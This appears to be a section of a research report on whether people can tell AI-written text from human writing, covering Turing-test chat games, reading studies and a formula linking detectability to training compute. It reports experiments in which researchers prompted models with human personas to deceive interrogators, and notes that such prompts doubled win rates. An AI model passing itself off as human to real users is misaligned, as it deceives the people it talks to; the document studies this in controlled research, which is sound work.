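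ELIZA is very easy to detect, though, so detecting it does not show that people could notice a subtle fault. A better experiment would include several language models of increasing training compute. It would show how small a difference the judges can detect and test whether the amount of text they need rises with compute, as the scaling law predicts.

A model can pass even a well-controlled test for two reasons. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a failure of encoding, in which the text contains no information about its source, from a failure of readout, in which the information is there but the judge does not use it. In their experiment, a simple statistical classifier told GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, well above the human judges. In the Direct Approach, D describes the information in the text about its source, and the slowdown factor S describes how much of it the judge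 misses. A human test measures only the ratio S/D, so estimating S requires a separate figure for D.

A machine win rate well above 50% does not fit the formula, because a judge who only misses evidence cannot do worse than guessing. Interrogators who consistently take the machine for the human have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### From 50% to 90%

The judge in the Direct Approach reads until 90% confident. Most Turing tests instead end at a time limit, and the researchers then test whether the judges' accuracy differs from 50%. A model can pass such a test at 200 tokens and still be easy to identify at 5,000.

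Accuracy at a fixed length can be converted into k-performance if evidence builds up steadily. Suppose each witness writes n tokens and the judge notices a fraction 1/S of the evidence. The total evidence about one witness then averages nD/S. If it is the sum of many small pieces, it is roughly normally distributed with a variance of twice that average. This gives:

accuracy with one witness = Φ(√(nD/2S))

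accuracy with two witnesses = Φ(√(nD/S))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first formula assumes the judge knows that half the partners are machines. The next table, also a new calculation, gives the expected accuracy for different values of n, expressed as fractions of the k-performance.

| Tokens per witness, as a share of k-performance | Two-party accuracy | Three-party accuracy |
|---|---|---|
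| 1% | 54% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 66% |
| 25% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 100% | 83% | 91% |
| 200% | 91% | 97% |

At 100%, a two-party judge is right only 83% of the time, although k-performance refers to 90% confidence. The judge in the Direct Approach does better with the same average amount of text because it stops early in clear cases and reads more in doubtful ones. The three-party figures are higher because the judge sees two texts.

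Accuracy should therefore rise above 50% long before a judge could be 90% confident, so passing a short test can be evidence of a much longer k-performance. Suppose a model wins 50 of 100 three-party games in which each witness writes 100 tokens. Interrogator accuracy is then unlikely to be above 60%, and the formula puts the k-performance at about 2,700 tokens or more. But that figure depends entirely on evidence building up at a steady rate. If a model's faults show only in long texts, the true k-performance could be much shorter. The conversion also assumes that judges miss some of the evidence. A judge who notices all of it but updates too little on it would still favor the same witness as an ideal judge, and so would be just as accurate.

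An accuracy of 70% or 80% gives a much better estimate of the k-performance than one near 50% or 100%, where a few games going the other way would change the estimate a great deal.

### Longer and stricter tests

Several people have proposed tests that would be harder to dismiss. The best known would settle a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who holds that none will by then. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews per round. A session has at least three rounds. Those interviewed may invent their life stories.

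For the computer to pass, at least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four witnesses from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the human witnesses. The ranking guards against judges who call everybody human. A committee chooses the judges, who need not have expertise in AI. The committee has one member from each side and a third whom those two select.

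*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) appeared after claims that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. It reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot's conversation lacking, did not treat a $20,000 bet as won, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

Barnett has written forecasting questions about such tests. One of them, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about Kurzweil's bet. In October 2025 they gave his side an 85% chance.

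Barnett also wrote the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges and witnesses all try in good faith to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses.

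Although the conditions are strict, the pass mark is lenient. With five human witnesses, the machine passes even if half the judges identify it, three times the rate expected from guessing. A pass would therefore not show that experts need more than two hours of text to identify the machine.

A two-hour test would come much closer to the text lengths that matter for the compute estimate. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a witness would send about 90 messages. If each message reached 300 characters, they would total about 6,000 tokens, slightly more than a typical scientific paper.

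The bet remains open until the end of 2029. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for when an AI would pass the long, informed, adversarial test was May 2029. Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more as future work in May 2026, so the available evidence for the comparison comes from shorter and easier tests.

### Deciding how much weight a study deserves

- Count the tokens each witness wrote. If the researchers give only minutes or messages, use a range.
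- Check that the model's training compute is known or can be estimated.
- Set aside a two-party score that comes without the corresponding score for real people.
- Look for a weak control that the judges caught, in conversations of similar length.
- Use the confidence interval for accuracy, whatever the researchers say about passing.
- Treat a length obtained from untrained, unpaid judges without feedback as probably too long for experts.
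- Give more weight to accuracies between about 60% and 90%, where the conversion to k-performance is most stable.

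## What live chat tests found

Large live tests of modern language models began in 2023 with two-party games. From 2025, researchers also published results from three-party games, and interrogators easily won the early ones. By 2026, some models were winning more than half their games against real people, but only when they were told what kind of person to imitate.

### Two-party games in 2023 and 2024

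The largest test was a website game built by AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month and made over 10 million guesses. Chats lasted two minutes, and each side usually sent four or five messages. Partners took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, 60% when the partner was a bot and 73% when it was a person.

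Players therefore called 40% of bots and 73% of people human. If half the partners had been bots, players would have been right about 66.5% of the time. (This and the other half-and-half figures in this section are new calculations.) The overall score is slightly higher because more than half the partners were people.

The bots ran on GPT-4, AI21's own Jurassic-2 and a model from Cohere. The 60% figure pools all of them, so it cannot be matched to any one amount of training compute. The developers gave each bot a name, an age, a job and a personality, and told some of them to use slang and make spelling mistakes. They also supplied local news and weather, delayed the replies to imitate typing, and had some bots leave the chat if the player was offensive. Many human players made the game harder by pretending to be bots, so players might have done better if their human partners had all behaved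 normally.

Some popular tactics did not work. Players often took typing mistakes as a sign of a human, but they identified bots only 54.7% of the time in 26,000 chats that included a comment about spelling. Asking about personal relationships, opinions or religion made almost no difference. Players did better in about 2,500 chats about geopolitical conflicts, where they identified bots 68% of the time, perhaps because the developers had not given the bots enough information about current events.

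Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego (UCSD) ran longer games for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Interrogators had up to five minutes per game and learned afterward whether their partner was a human or an AI. They called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games and real people human in 66%. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 58% of the time.

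A follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used 500 people from Prolific. One group served as human witnesses. The other four groups were interrogators, with one group assigned to each of GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, ELIZA and the human witnesses. Each interrogator played one five-minute game, and those who questioned GPT-4 judged it human 54% of the time.

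The title overstates the result. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which is close to 50%, but they judged real people human 67% of the time. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4, they would have been right about 57% of the time. Each group had about 100 members, so the 13-point gap is on the edge of what chance could produce. GPT-4 was probably detectable, but only barely.

Accuracy was lower in these five-minute games than in AI21's two-minute ones. Practice may partly explain this, since people could play *Human or Not?* as often as they liked and saw a running score, while the 2024 interrogators played once. The models and prompts also differed.

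### Three-party games with GPT-4

GPT-4 did much worse when interrogators could compare it with a person. *A Rigorous Turing Test*, by Temtsin and colleagues, describes 37 three-party games that lasted 14 minutes on average. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, a version of GPT-4, in 97% of them. Even with so few games, the 95% interval is about 86% to over 99%. Jones and Bergen cite another three-party study, by Restrepo Echavarría, in which interrogators also identified GPT-4 more than 90% of the time.

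The three-party format explains little of this difference. If evidence builds up steadily, interrogators who are right 57% of the time with one witness should be right about 60% with two. Longer conversations should also raise accuracy, but 14 minutes is less than three times as long as five. The prompts and interrogators also differed, and the published results cannot separate their effects.

### Five-minute games with GPT-4.5 and Llama

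Jones and Bergen then ran a much larger three-party test with newer models. They first tested 126 UCSD psychology students (average age 21), who received course credit, then repeated the experiment with 158 Prolific workers (average age 39), who received a flat $13.75 for about 50 minutes. The preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, appeared in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version with an additional experiment in May 2026.

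Participants played up to four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. As interrogators, they chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each with a prompt that described a persona. They also chatted with one of those two models without the persona, and with either ELIZA or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Interrogators could stop early, and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with 8 messages per conversation.

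The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

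When the models used the persona, both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than chance, but only Prolific workers did so with Llama. Students picked Llama slightly less than half the time, which is compatible with guessing. The 95% interval for their accuracy against Llama runs from about 45% to 64%, so they may have had some ability to recognise it.

Without the persona, students identified both models well above chance. The Prolific results for the same models did not differ significantly from 50%, but they came from only 70 to 76 games each. The interval for GPT-4.5's win rate runs from about 32% to 53%, which is weak evidence that the model was indistinguishable from a person. Neither GPT-4.5 without the persona nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

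### The effect of the persona prompt

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised Llama's from 38% to 56%. It told the model to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without the persona still received a lot of help. Their prompt told them they were taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human. It also contained the instructions for human participants, a description of the chat interface and news from after the model's training. The software gave every model a name, a city and the current time.

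Both versions also included facts the participants would know, such as the current psychology courses for the student games and the payment for the Prolific games. The gain therefore came from describing a character and a way of writing.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona after testing five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, where this prompt and these two models did best. The main experiment used new participants, so chance successes in the exploratory study did not inflate the win rates there. But those win rates are for a carefully chosen prompt, and an ordinary prompt might do much worse.

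They argue that a pass still counts if the model needed a prompt, because every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Prompting still matters for the compute estimate, because a model trained with a fixed amount of compute was easy or hard to detect depending on its instructions.

GPT-4.5 played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but the human witnesses received no persona. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character.

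### Why students were more accurate

Across all the machines, students picked the real person in 61% of games and Prolific workers in 47%, according to a new calculation from the published counts. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use knowledge they shared with the human witness, such as campus slang and places to eat.

Shared knowledge may not fully explain the difference. Students were more accurate than Prolific workers against every machine, including ELIZA, and with all but one of the question types the researchers compared. They may have tried harder or been better at the task. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo.

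Practice had at most a small effect. Interrogators recruited through Prolific became more accurate as they played more games, but students did not. Neither group did significantly better the second time they met a model with the persona prompt. Interrogators got no feedback between rounds, which may explain why they didn't improve more.

### Fifteen-minute games

Jones and Bergen ran a replication with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games to test whether five minutes had been too short. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

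| Machine witness | Games won | Games played | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 | 150 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 84 | 151 | 56% |
| ELIZA | 16 | 95 | 17% |

Llama's result was not significantly different from chance, and GPT-5's was only marginally above chance after a correction for multiple tests. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had in five-minute tests with Prolific workers, but the time limit had changed as well as the model.

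Llama allows a better comparison because the model, the type of prompt and the recruitment site stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. The extra time may have helped interrogators, but neither fall is statistically significant by itself. Each person also played fewer games in the replication, which could explain the change instead.

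Other evidence on length is mixed. In the five-minute experiment, interrogators were more accurate in longer games against Llama and less accurate in longer games against ELIZA, with no significant relationship overall. These comparisons are hard to interpret because interrogators chose when to stop, and someone who notices an obvious sign of a machine may finish quickly and be right. In the fifteen-minute games, where nobody could stop early, the number of messages had no significant effect.

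*Inverse Turing Bench* grouped its transcripts of the five-minute games by length and also found no simple relationship between length and accuracy. The original interrogators' accuracy was near chance in most groups, although some automatic judges did much better on the same transcripts.

### Questions and reasons

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included the kind of questions Turing had imagined, which tested knowledge or reasoning. The researchers classified the conversations with GPT-4o, which they had found in earlier work to agree with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

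Interrogators were most accurate when they sent strange messages or tried to make the witness abandon its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as falling in love, so models can easily describe them. Jones and Bergen also caution that the unusual tactics may not have caused the higher accuracy, since the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway.

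After each game, the interrogator explained the verdict. The most common reasons concerned writing style, such as typing mistakes or informal language (27%), and the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts were more often correct when the interrogator cited how directly a witness answered questions or what a witness did not know. A witness who did not know something that an AI would know was often the real person.

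Interrogators who were more confident in their verdict were more likely to be right about ELIZA and GPT-4o, but more likely to be wrong about GPT-4.5 using the persona, the most successful machine. The Direct Approach's formula, by contrast, assumes a well-calibrated judge.

### A slower test in Finnish

*Cultural Competence in Context* describes a three-party test that Segersven and Henttonen ran in Finland in May 2026. They expected Finnish to be difficult for a language model because there is less training text in Finnish than in English, and spoken Finnish differs greatly from formal writing. The 36 participants who completed the experiment acted as judges and human respondents at the same time. A judge typed a question and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time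 limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for accuracy is wide, roughly 35% to 67% without the undecided verdicts, so Finnish judges could have been somewhat better than chance.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt for its persona. The persona was a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who writes briefly, hesitates and sometimes forgets things. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human one. Matching the length removed a clue that might have identified the machine, and they acknowledge that this may have helped the model.

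Judges again relied heavily on style. In 23 assessments, they cited colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human. Of these, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges did better when they looked for personal memories and tastes, or for known limitations of language models.

The paper also cites an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and facts of climbing right but could not discuss fear or training discipline convincingly. People with specialised experience may therefore notice faults that small talk does not reveal.

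### Group chats and imitations of one person

Some researchers have changed the format further. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) put two people in a chat with one machine, and the people tried to recognise each other. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) placed people and language models in groups of four for three-minute conversations without a set topic. Everyone then had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many people were in the room.

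The study had 17 human participants, of whom 13 worked or studied in computing. The machines were four small open models with between 7 and about 20 billion parameters. Human judges were right 72% of the time, ranging from 64% to 74% depending on the model. The machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes.

It is unclear what the 72% accuracy measures. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which would make random guessing right only 12.5% of the time. But they also report that only half of the participants whom judges called human were human, and that judges found 66% of the real humans. These figures are consistent with 72% accuracy if accuracy means the share of individual participants whom judges labelled correctly, and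 about 28% of participants were human. In that case, calling every participant a machine would also have scored 72%.

The same figures imply that judges called about 25% of the machines human. If there had been equal numbers of people and machines, the judges would have been right about 70% of the time. They could tell the two apart, but less reliably than the comparison with 12.5% suggests.

The Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues tests whether a machine can pass as a particular person. Their system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew on ten years of one researcher's messages, his autobiography and his personality test results. The interrogators were his friends and colleagues, and nobody told them beforehand that an AI was taking part.

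Interrogators chose the system over a friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither that result nor the system's 7 wins in 20 rounds against the researcher himself differs significantly from chance. In a separate experiment without AI, people who knew each other well identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, so the task is difficult even when all the players are human.

At the end, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. Some others had noticed faults, such as too many emojis or the same greeting three times, but had not suspected an AI. An interrogator who rejects the system may only have decided that it is not their friend, so the results are weaker evidence about whether people can recognise a machine.

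The study also did not test interrogators who were paid for catching a machine. Prizes for correct guesses applied only to the rounds between humans, and participants received $10 in the rounds with the AI whatever they chose. The Turing Hotel comes closer to a test with experts, since most of its participants had a background in computing. Their accuracy was 73%, but they faced much smaller models than GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1 405B.

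### How much the witnesses wrote

Comparing any of these results with the Direct Approach requires knowing how many tokens each witness wrote. In Jones and Bergen's median five-minute game, the witness sent four messages, which could hold at most about 270 tokens in total.

The simulated typing speed sets a lower maximum for the machines' output. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the software delayed each machine message by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus time for reading and thinking. A machine that typed without pause could send about 840 characters, or 190 tokens, in 4.2 minutes and about 670 tokens in 15 minutes.

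Actual messages were probably far shorter. People in the Turing Hotel averaged 5.3 words per message, and messages in the AI rounds of the Personal Imitation Game averaged 7.9. At those lengths, four messages contain 21 to 32 words, or about 30 to 40 tokens.

*Inverse Turing Bench* points to a similar length. It kept only dialogues with a length of 50 or more, which left 557 of the 1,023 games. The unit is probably words, because people could hardly exchange 50 messages in five minutes. If so, a typical conversation had a little over 50 words, perhaps half of them from the witness.

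The next table applies the same range of message lengths to the other chats. For the Finnish test, it uses an example from the paper, in which the two answers are 32 and 35 words long in English translation. All the token figures are new estimates.

| Test | Messages per witness | Likely tokens per witness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?*, 2 minutes | 4 to 5 | 30–50 | 110 |
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | 4 | 30–40 | 190 |
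| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | 11 | 80–120 | 670 |
| Personal Imitation Game, 10 minutes | 12 to 14 | 120–150 | none |
| Finnish test, no time limit | 5 | about 220 | none |

The estimates for Jones and Bergen's games could be too low because witnesses could send only one message at a time, while people in a group chat often split a thought over several short ones. If each message had 15 words instead, a witness would have written about 80 tokens in five minutes and 220 in fifteen. Jones and Bergen have published the full transcripts, so a direct count could replace these estimates.

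## What reading studies found

People in reading studies usually judge finished texts that are much longer than the 30 to 40 tokens a witness probably wrote in a five-minute game. Most researchers show the whole text at once, although a game called RoFT reveals it sentence by sentence.

Readers' accuracy ranges from slightly worse than guessing to nearly perfect, and seems to depend more on who is reading than on how long the text is. Many researchers report separate accuracy figures for human and AI texts. For those studies, the combined accuracy given here is the average of the two figures, calculated for this report.

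### Lay readers before 2025

Lay readers could once recognise machine text slightly more often than chance, but they lost this advantage as models improved. In 2021, Clark and colleagues asked people to judge stories, news articles and recipes. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these readers were right 58% of the time about texts from OpenAI's GPT-2 and 50% about texts from its larger successor, GPT-3. The scaling law also predicts lower accuracy for the larger model.

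People did no better in later studies of short self-descriptions, such as dating and Airbnb profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, in which 4,600 participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Many followed the same mistaken rules rather than simply guessing. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch and colleagues report that participants were 5% more likely to suspect AI when a text had grammatical problems, although such texts were 15% less likely to come from an AI. Participants' mistakes were consistent enough that a program could partly predict their verdicts.

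Readers did worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. Participants were right 46.6% of the time. The five poems they least often judged human were all by real poets, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Porter and Machery suggest that non-expert readers find AI poems easier to understand and mistake the complexity of human poems for incoherence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticised the AI poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

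Chein and colleagues (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested 203 people on texts from GPT-3.5. Participants were right about 57% of news texts and 78% of social media comments. Comments are usually shorter than news articles, so the kind of text must have mattered more than its length. Participants also did better when they saw a human text and an AI text side by side, as the formulas for one and two witnesses imply.

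### Lay readers in 2025 and 2026

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026), the newest large study of lay readers, found that they could barely tell AI news texts from human ones. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements, and their ratings of human and AI texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 51% if the ratings are normally distributed. Texts from open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as hard to identify as texts from GPT-4o. Because readers were at chance even with the small models, the study cannot show whether detection gets harder as training compute increases. Some participants did better than others, particularly those who said they were familiar with fake news. Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, probably because people got tired.

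Zaitsu and colleagues analysed how 390 Japanese adults judged eight comments about government policy, one written by a person and seven by AI systems including GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. The human comment had 476 characters and the AI ones had 483 to 746. They grouped participants by how they explained their judgements, and even the most accurate group, which looked for broader patterns in the text, scored near chance. The scoring was strict because participants answered on a seven-point scale and the researchers counted the middle answer as wrong. The study also included only one human text, so it provides little evidence of how often these readers would mistake human writing for AI text.

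A few lay groups have done better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly classified 66% of narrative texts as human-written or AI-written. But only two of the 24 results for text were significantly above 50%, and Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance.

That count may understate how well people detect AI text. Ramos calculated each confidence interval from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts they judged. With this method, even a perfect score from two readers gives an interval that starts at 34%, so a very small panel can never count as better than chance. One such panel was two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme. They recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

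### Learning from feedback

In Clark's 2021 study, brief training before the test raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues told people after every judgement whether they were right.

In one study, 254 native Czech speakers, mostly university graduates, each read 17 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair continued the same passage, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Each text was about 100 words long, and the passages came from many genres. Participants picked the text they thought was human and rated their confidence. One of the two conditions was a control, in which participants learned their results only at the end.

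Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The 65.1% is an average over the whole session, so it understates their accuracy by the end. The fitted learning rate implies that their accuracy rose from about 53% at the start to roughly 75% by the last pair, but this is a new calculation, and the actual scores rose much less smoothly. The group without feedback did not improve.

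Feedback also corrected people's confidence. Participants without it were wrong more often than right when they felt most certain. They tended to assume that the more readable text was human and that AI writing would be static and heavy with nouns. Some participants without feedback were wrong almost every time, probably because they kept applying a mistaken rule, but no such group appeared among those who got feedback.

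The large gain from 17 examples suggests that much of lay readers' difficulty comes from inexperience. The experiment was too short to show where the improvement would stop. Participants who had studied languages or literature did not differ significantly from those who had studied computer science, and people who often used AI did no better than the rest.

### Readers who write with chatbots

The most accurate readers of English in these studies were people who edit and write with chatbots for a living. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) began with five freelancers who each judged 60 articles. Four did not use chatbots for writing, although one used them daily for other purposes. These four were confident but correct about 52% of the time. The fifth edited AI text every day and was right about nearly every article.

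Russell and colleagues looked for more people like the fifth member of the first group, who had scored highly. Ten freelancers with experience of editing AI text took a trial of five articles that had fooled most of that group. Five passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. These four and the original high scorer formed a panel of five experts. The other five freelancers failed the trial despite their experience, so frequent use of chatbots doesn't by itself make someone a good judge. Zaitsu and colleagues also found that how often people used language models for writing made little difference to their accuracy.

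The panel judged 300 non-fiction articles in five rounds of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each of these, a model wrote an article of similar length with the same title. The human articles averaged about 730 words, or 950 tokens. The experts did not see the titles, did not know that the articles came in pairs and got no feedback. They explained each verdict in a paragraph and judged 8 to 12 articles an hour.

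The table gives the average accuracy of a single expert, calculated from the published error rates, and the accuracy of the panel's majority vote.

| Source of the AI articles | Average length, words | One expert | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 625 | 95% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 711 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 655 | 95% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 814 | 88% | 98% |
| o1-pro, altered to seem human | 816 | 83% | 100% |

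The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The Direct Approach describes one judge, so it should be compared with the accuracy of a single expert, which was about 91%. If five such judges made their mistakes independently, their majority would be wrong about two articles in 300, so the near-perfect vote is unsurprising. The first row is slightly too favourable because Russell and colleagues used the same 60 articles to select the experts. The other rows come from new articles.

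Paraphrasing made no difference. Trying to make o1-pro's articles seem human lowered the experts' average accuracy from 88% to 83%, and two experts account for nearly all of the drop. One, who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human, missed 25 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and all 30 of the altered ones. Another went from missing one o1-pro article to missing three, and from mistaking two human articles for AI to mistaking seven of 30. The four experts who usually recognised o1-pro's work averaged 95% in the round with ordinary articles and 92% in the one with altered articles, although the panel felt less confident about the altered set. Russell and colleagues did not retrain any model, whereas *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tests models fine-tuned on authors' books.

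The experts cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They also cited sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). AI articles tended to have flawless grammar, lists of three, optimistic endings and interviewees who all spoke alike. One expert noticed the recurring names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any unusual word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more correctly than AI, when the opposite was true.

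### Specialists in nine languages

Researchers who work with language models also did well in most languages. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 students and postdocs in language technology judged nearly 9,000 examples in their native languages. They usually saw a human text and an AI text and had to pick the human one. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.

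Accuracy varied greatly with the kind of text. It was 98% or higher for Chinese answers to online questions and for English peer reviews, 80% for Russian academic summaries, and about 50% for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on tweets partly to their short length. They think Wikipedia is difficult because models are trained on so much of it that they reproduce its style. In the easier genres, the human texts contained more specific names, dates and numbers than the AI texts and varied more in length and structure.

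One postdoc judged 300 pairs of Italian news articles for each of three models. The postdoc was right 99.7% of the time for a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 100% for GPT-4o, but only 88% for Anita, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for Italian. The smallest model was the hardest to recognise, the opposite of what you would expect from training compute alone. A single reader judged many of the datasets, and in some cases, including the Italian one, saw labelled examples first. Wang and colleagues chose these conditions to find the upper limit of human ability.

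### Teachers, examiners and subject experts

Knowing a subject or grading writing for a living has helped much less. Zaitsu and colleagues describe two experiments in which 89 novices and 200 teachers could not tell ChatGPT's texts from students' work, although more experienced teachers may have judged somewhat better. In one study Ramos reviewed, 60 trainee teachers correctly classified 49.9% of school essays. In another, 63 university lecturers read excerpts from academic texts in German and recognised 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones.

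Exam markers did worst, but they faced a different task. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to five psychology modules at a British university. The university failed to detect 94% of them. Markers reading for a grade may never consider whether a machine wrote the answer. Knowing to look for AI can make a large difference. In a small chat study that Ramos reviewed, accuracy was 85% when people knew their partner might be a chatbot and 52% when they didn't.

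In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) told eight urologists to look for AI writing in 60 abstracts of research papers from their own field. Each of 15 papers had four abstracts: the published one and one each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models wrote from the text of the paper with a target of 230 to 250 words, though most of their abstracts were longer.

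The eight urologists, only one of whom held a senior post, correctly identified 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the AI ones, for a combined accuracy of 56%. They recognised 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts, 51% of Gemini's and 40% of Claude's. They called Claude's abstracts human about as often as the real ones, so their combined accuracy for that model was 51%. Their confident verdicts were no more accurate than their hesitant ones. They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so a majority vote would not have helped them as it helped Russell's experts.

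Physicists did better with short research proposals. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, asked four faculty members or senior postdocs to judge 32 one-page plans, eight written by people and the rest by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. The reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, with individual scores between 59% and 88%. They looked for specific citations, insider jargon and realistic timetables, though they sometimes disagreed about what seemed human. Liu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to correct the grammar of the human plans, which removed a clue that Russell's experts found useful.

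Two newer AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified all 32 plans correctly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found similar ability on a much larger scale. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. The documents averaged about 750 words, close to the length of Russell's articles. Ordinary AI text of this length therefore still contains plenty of evidence about its source, which readers who perform at chance fail to use.

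### Texts closer to the length of a paper

The Direct Approach takes a scientific paper of about 5,600 tokens as its target. In one small study, *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, 13 specialists judged abstracts, then judged them again with an introduction and references added. On each of two less familiar topics, the number who recognised ChatGPT's work rose from four to nine. On a familiar topic, it rose from seven to ten. The extra text evidently helped, but the references may have helped more than their length suggests, because chatbots of that period often invented them.

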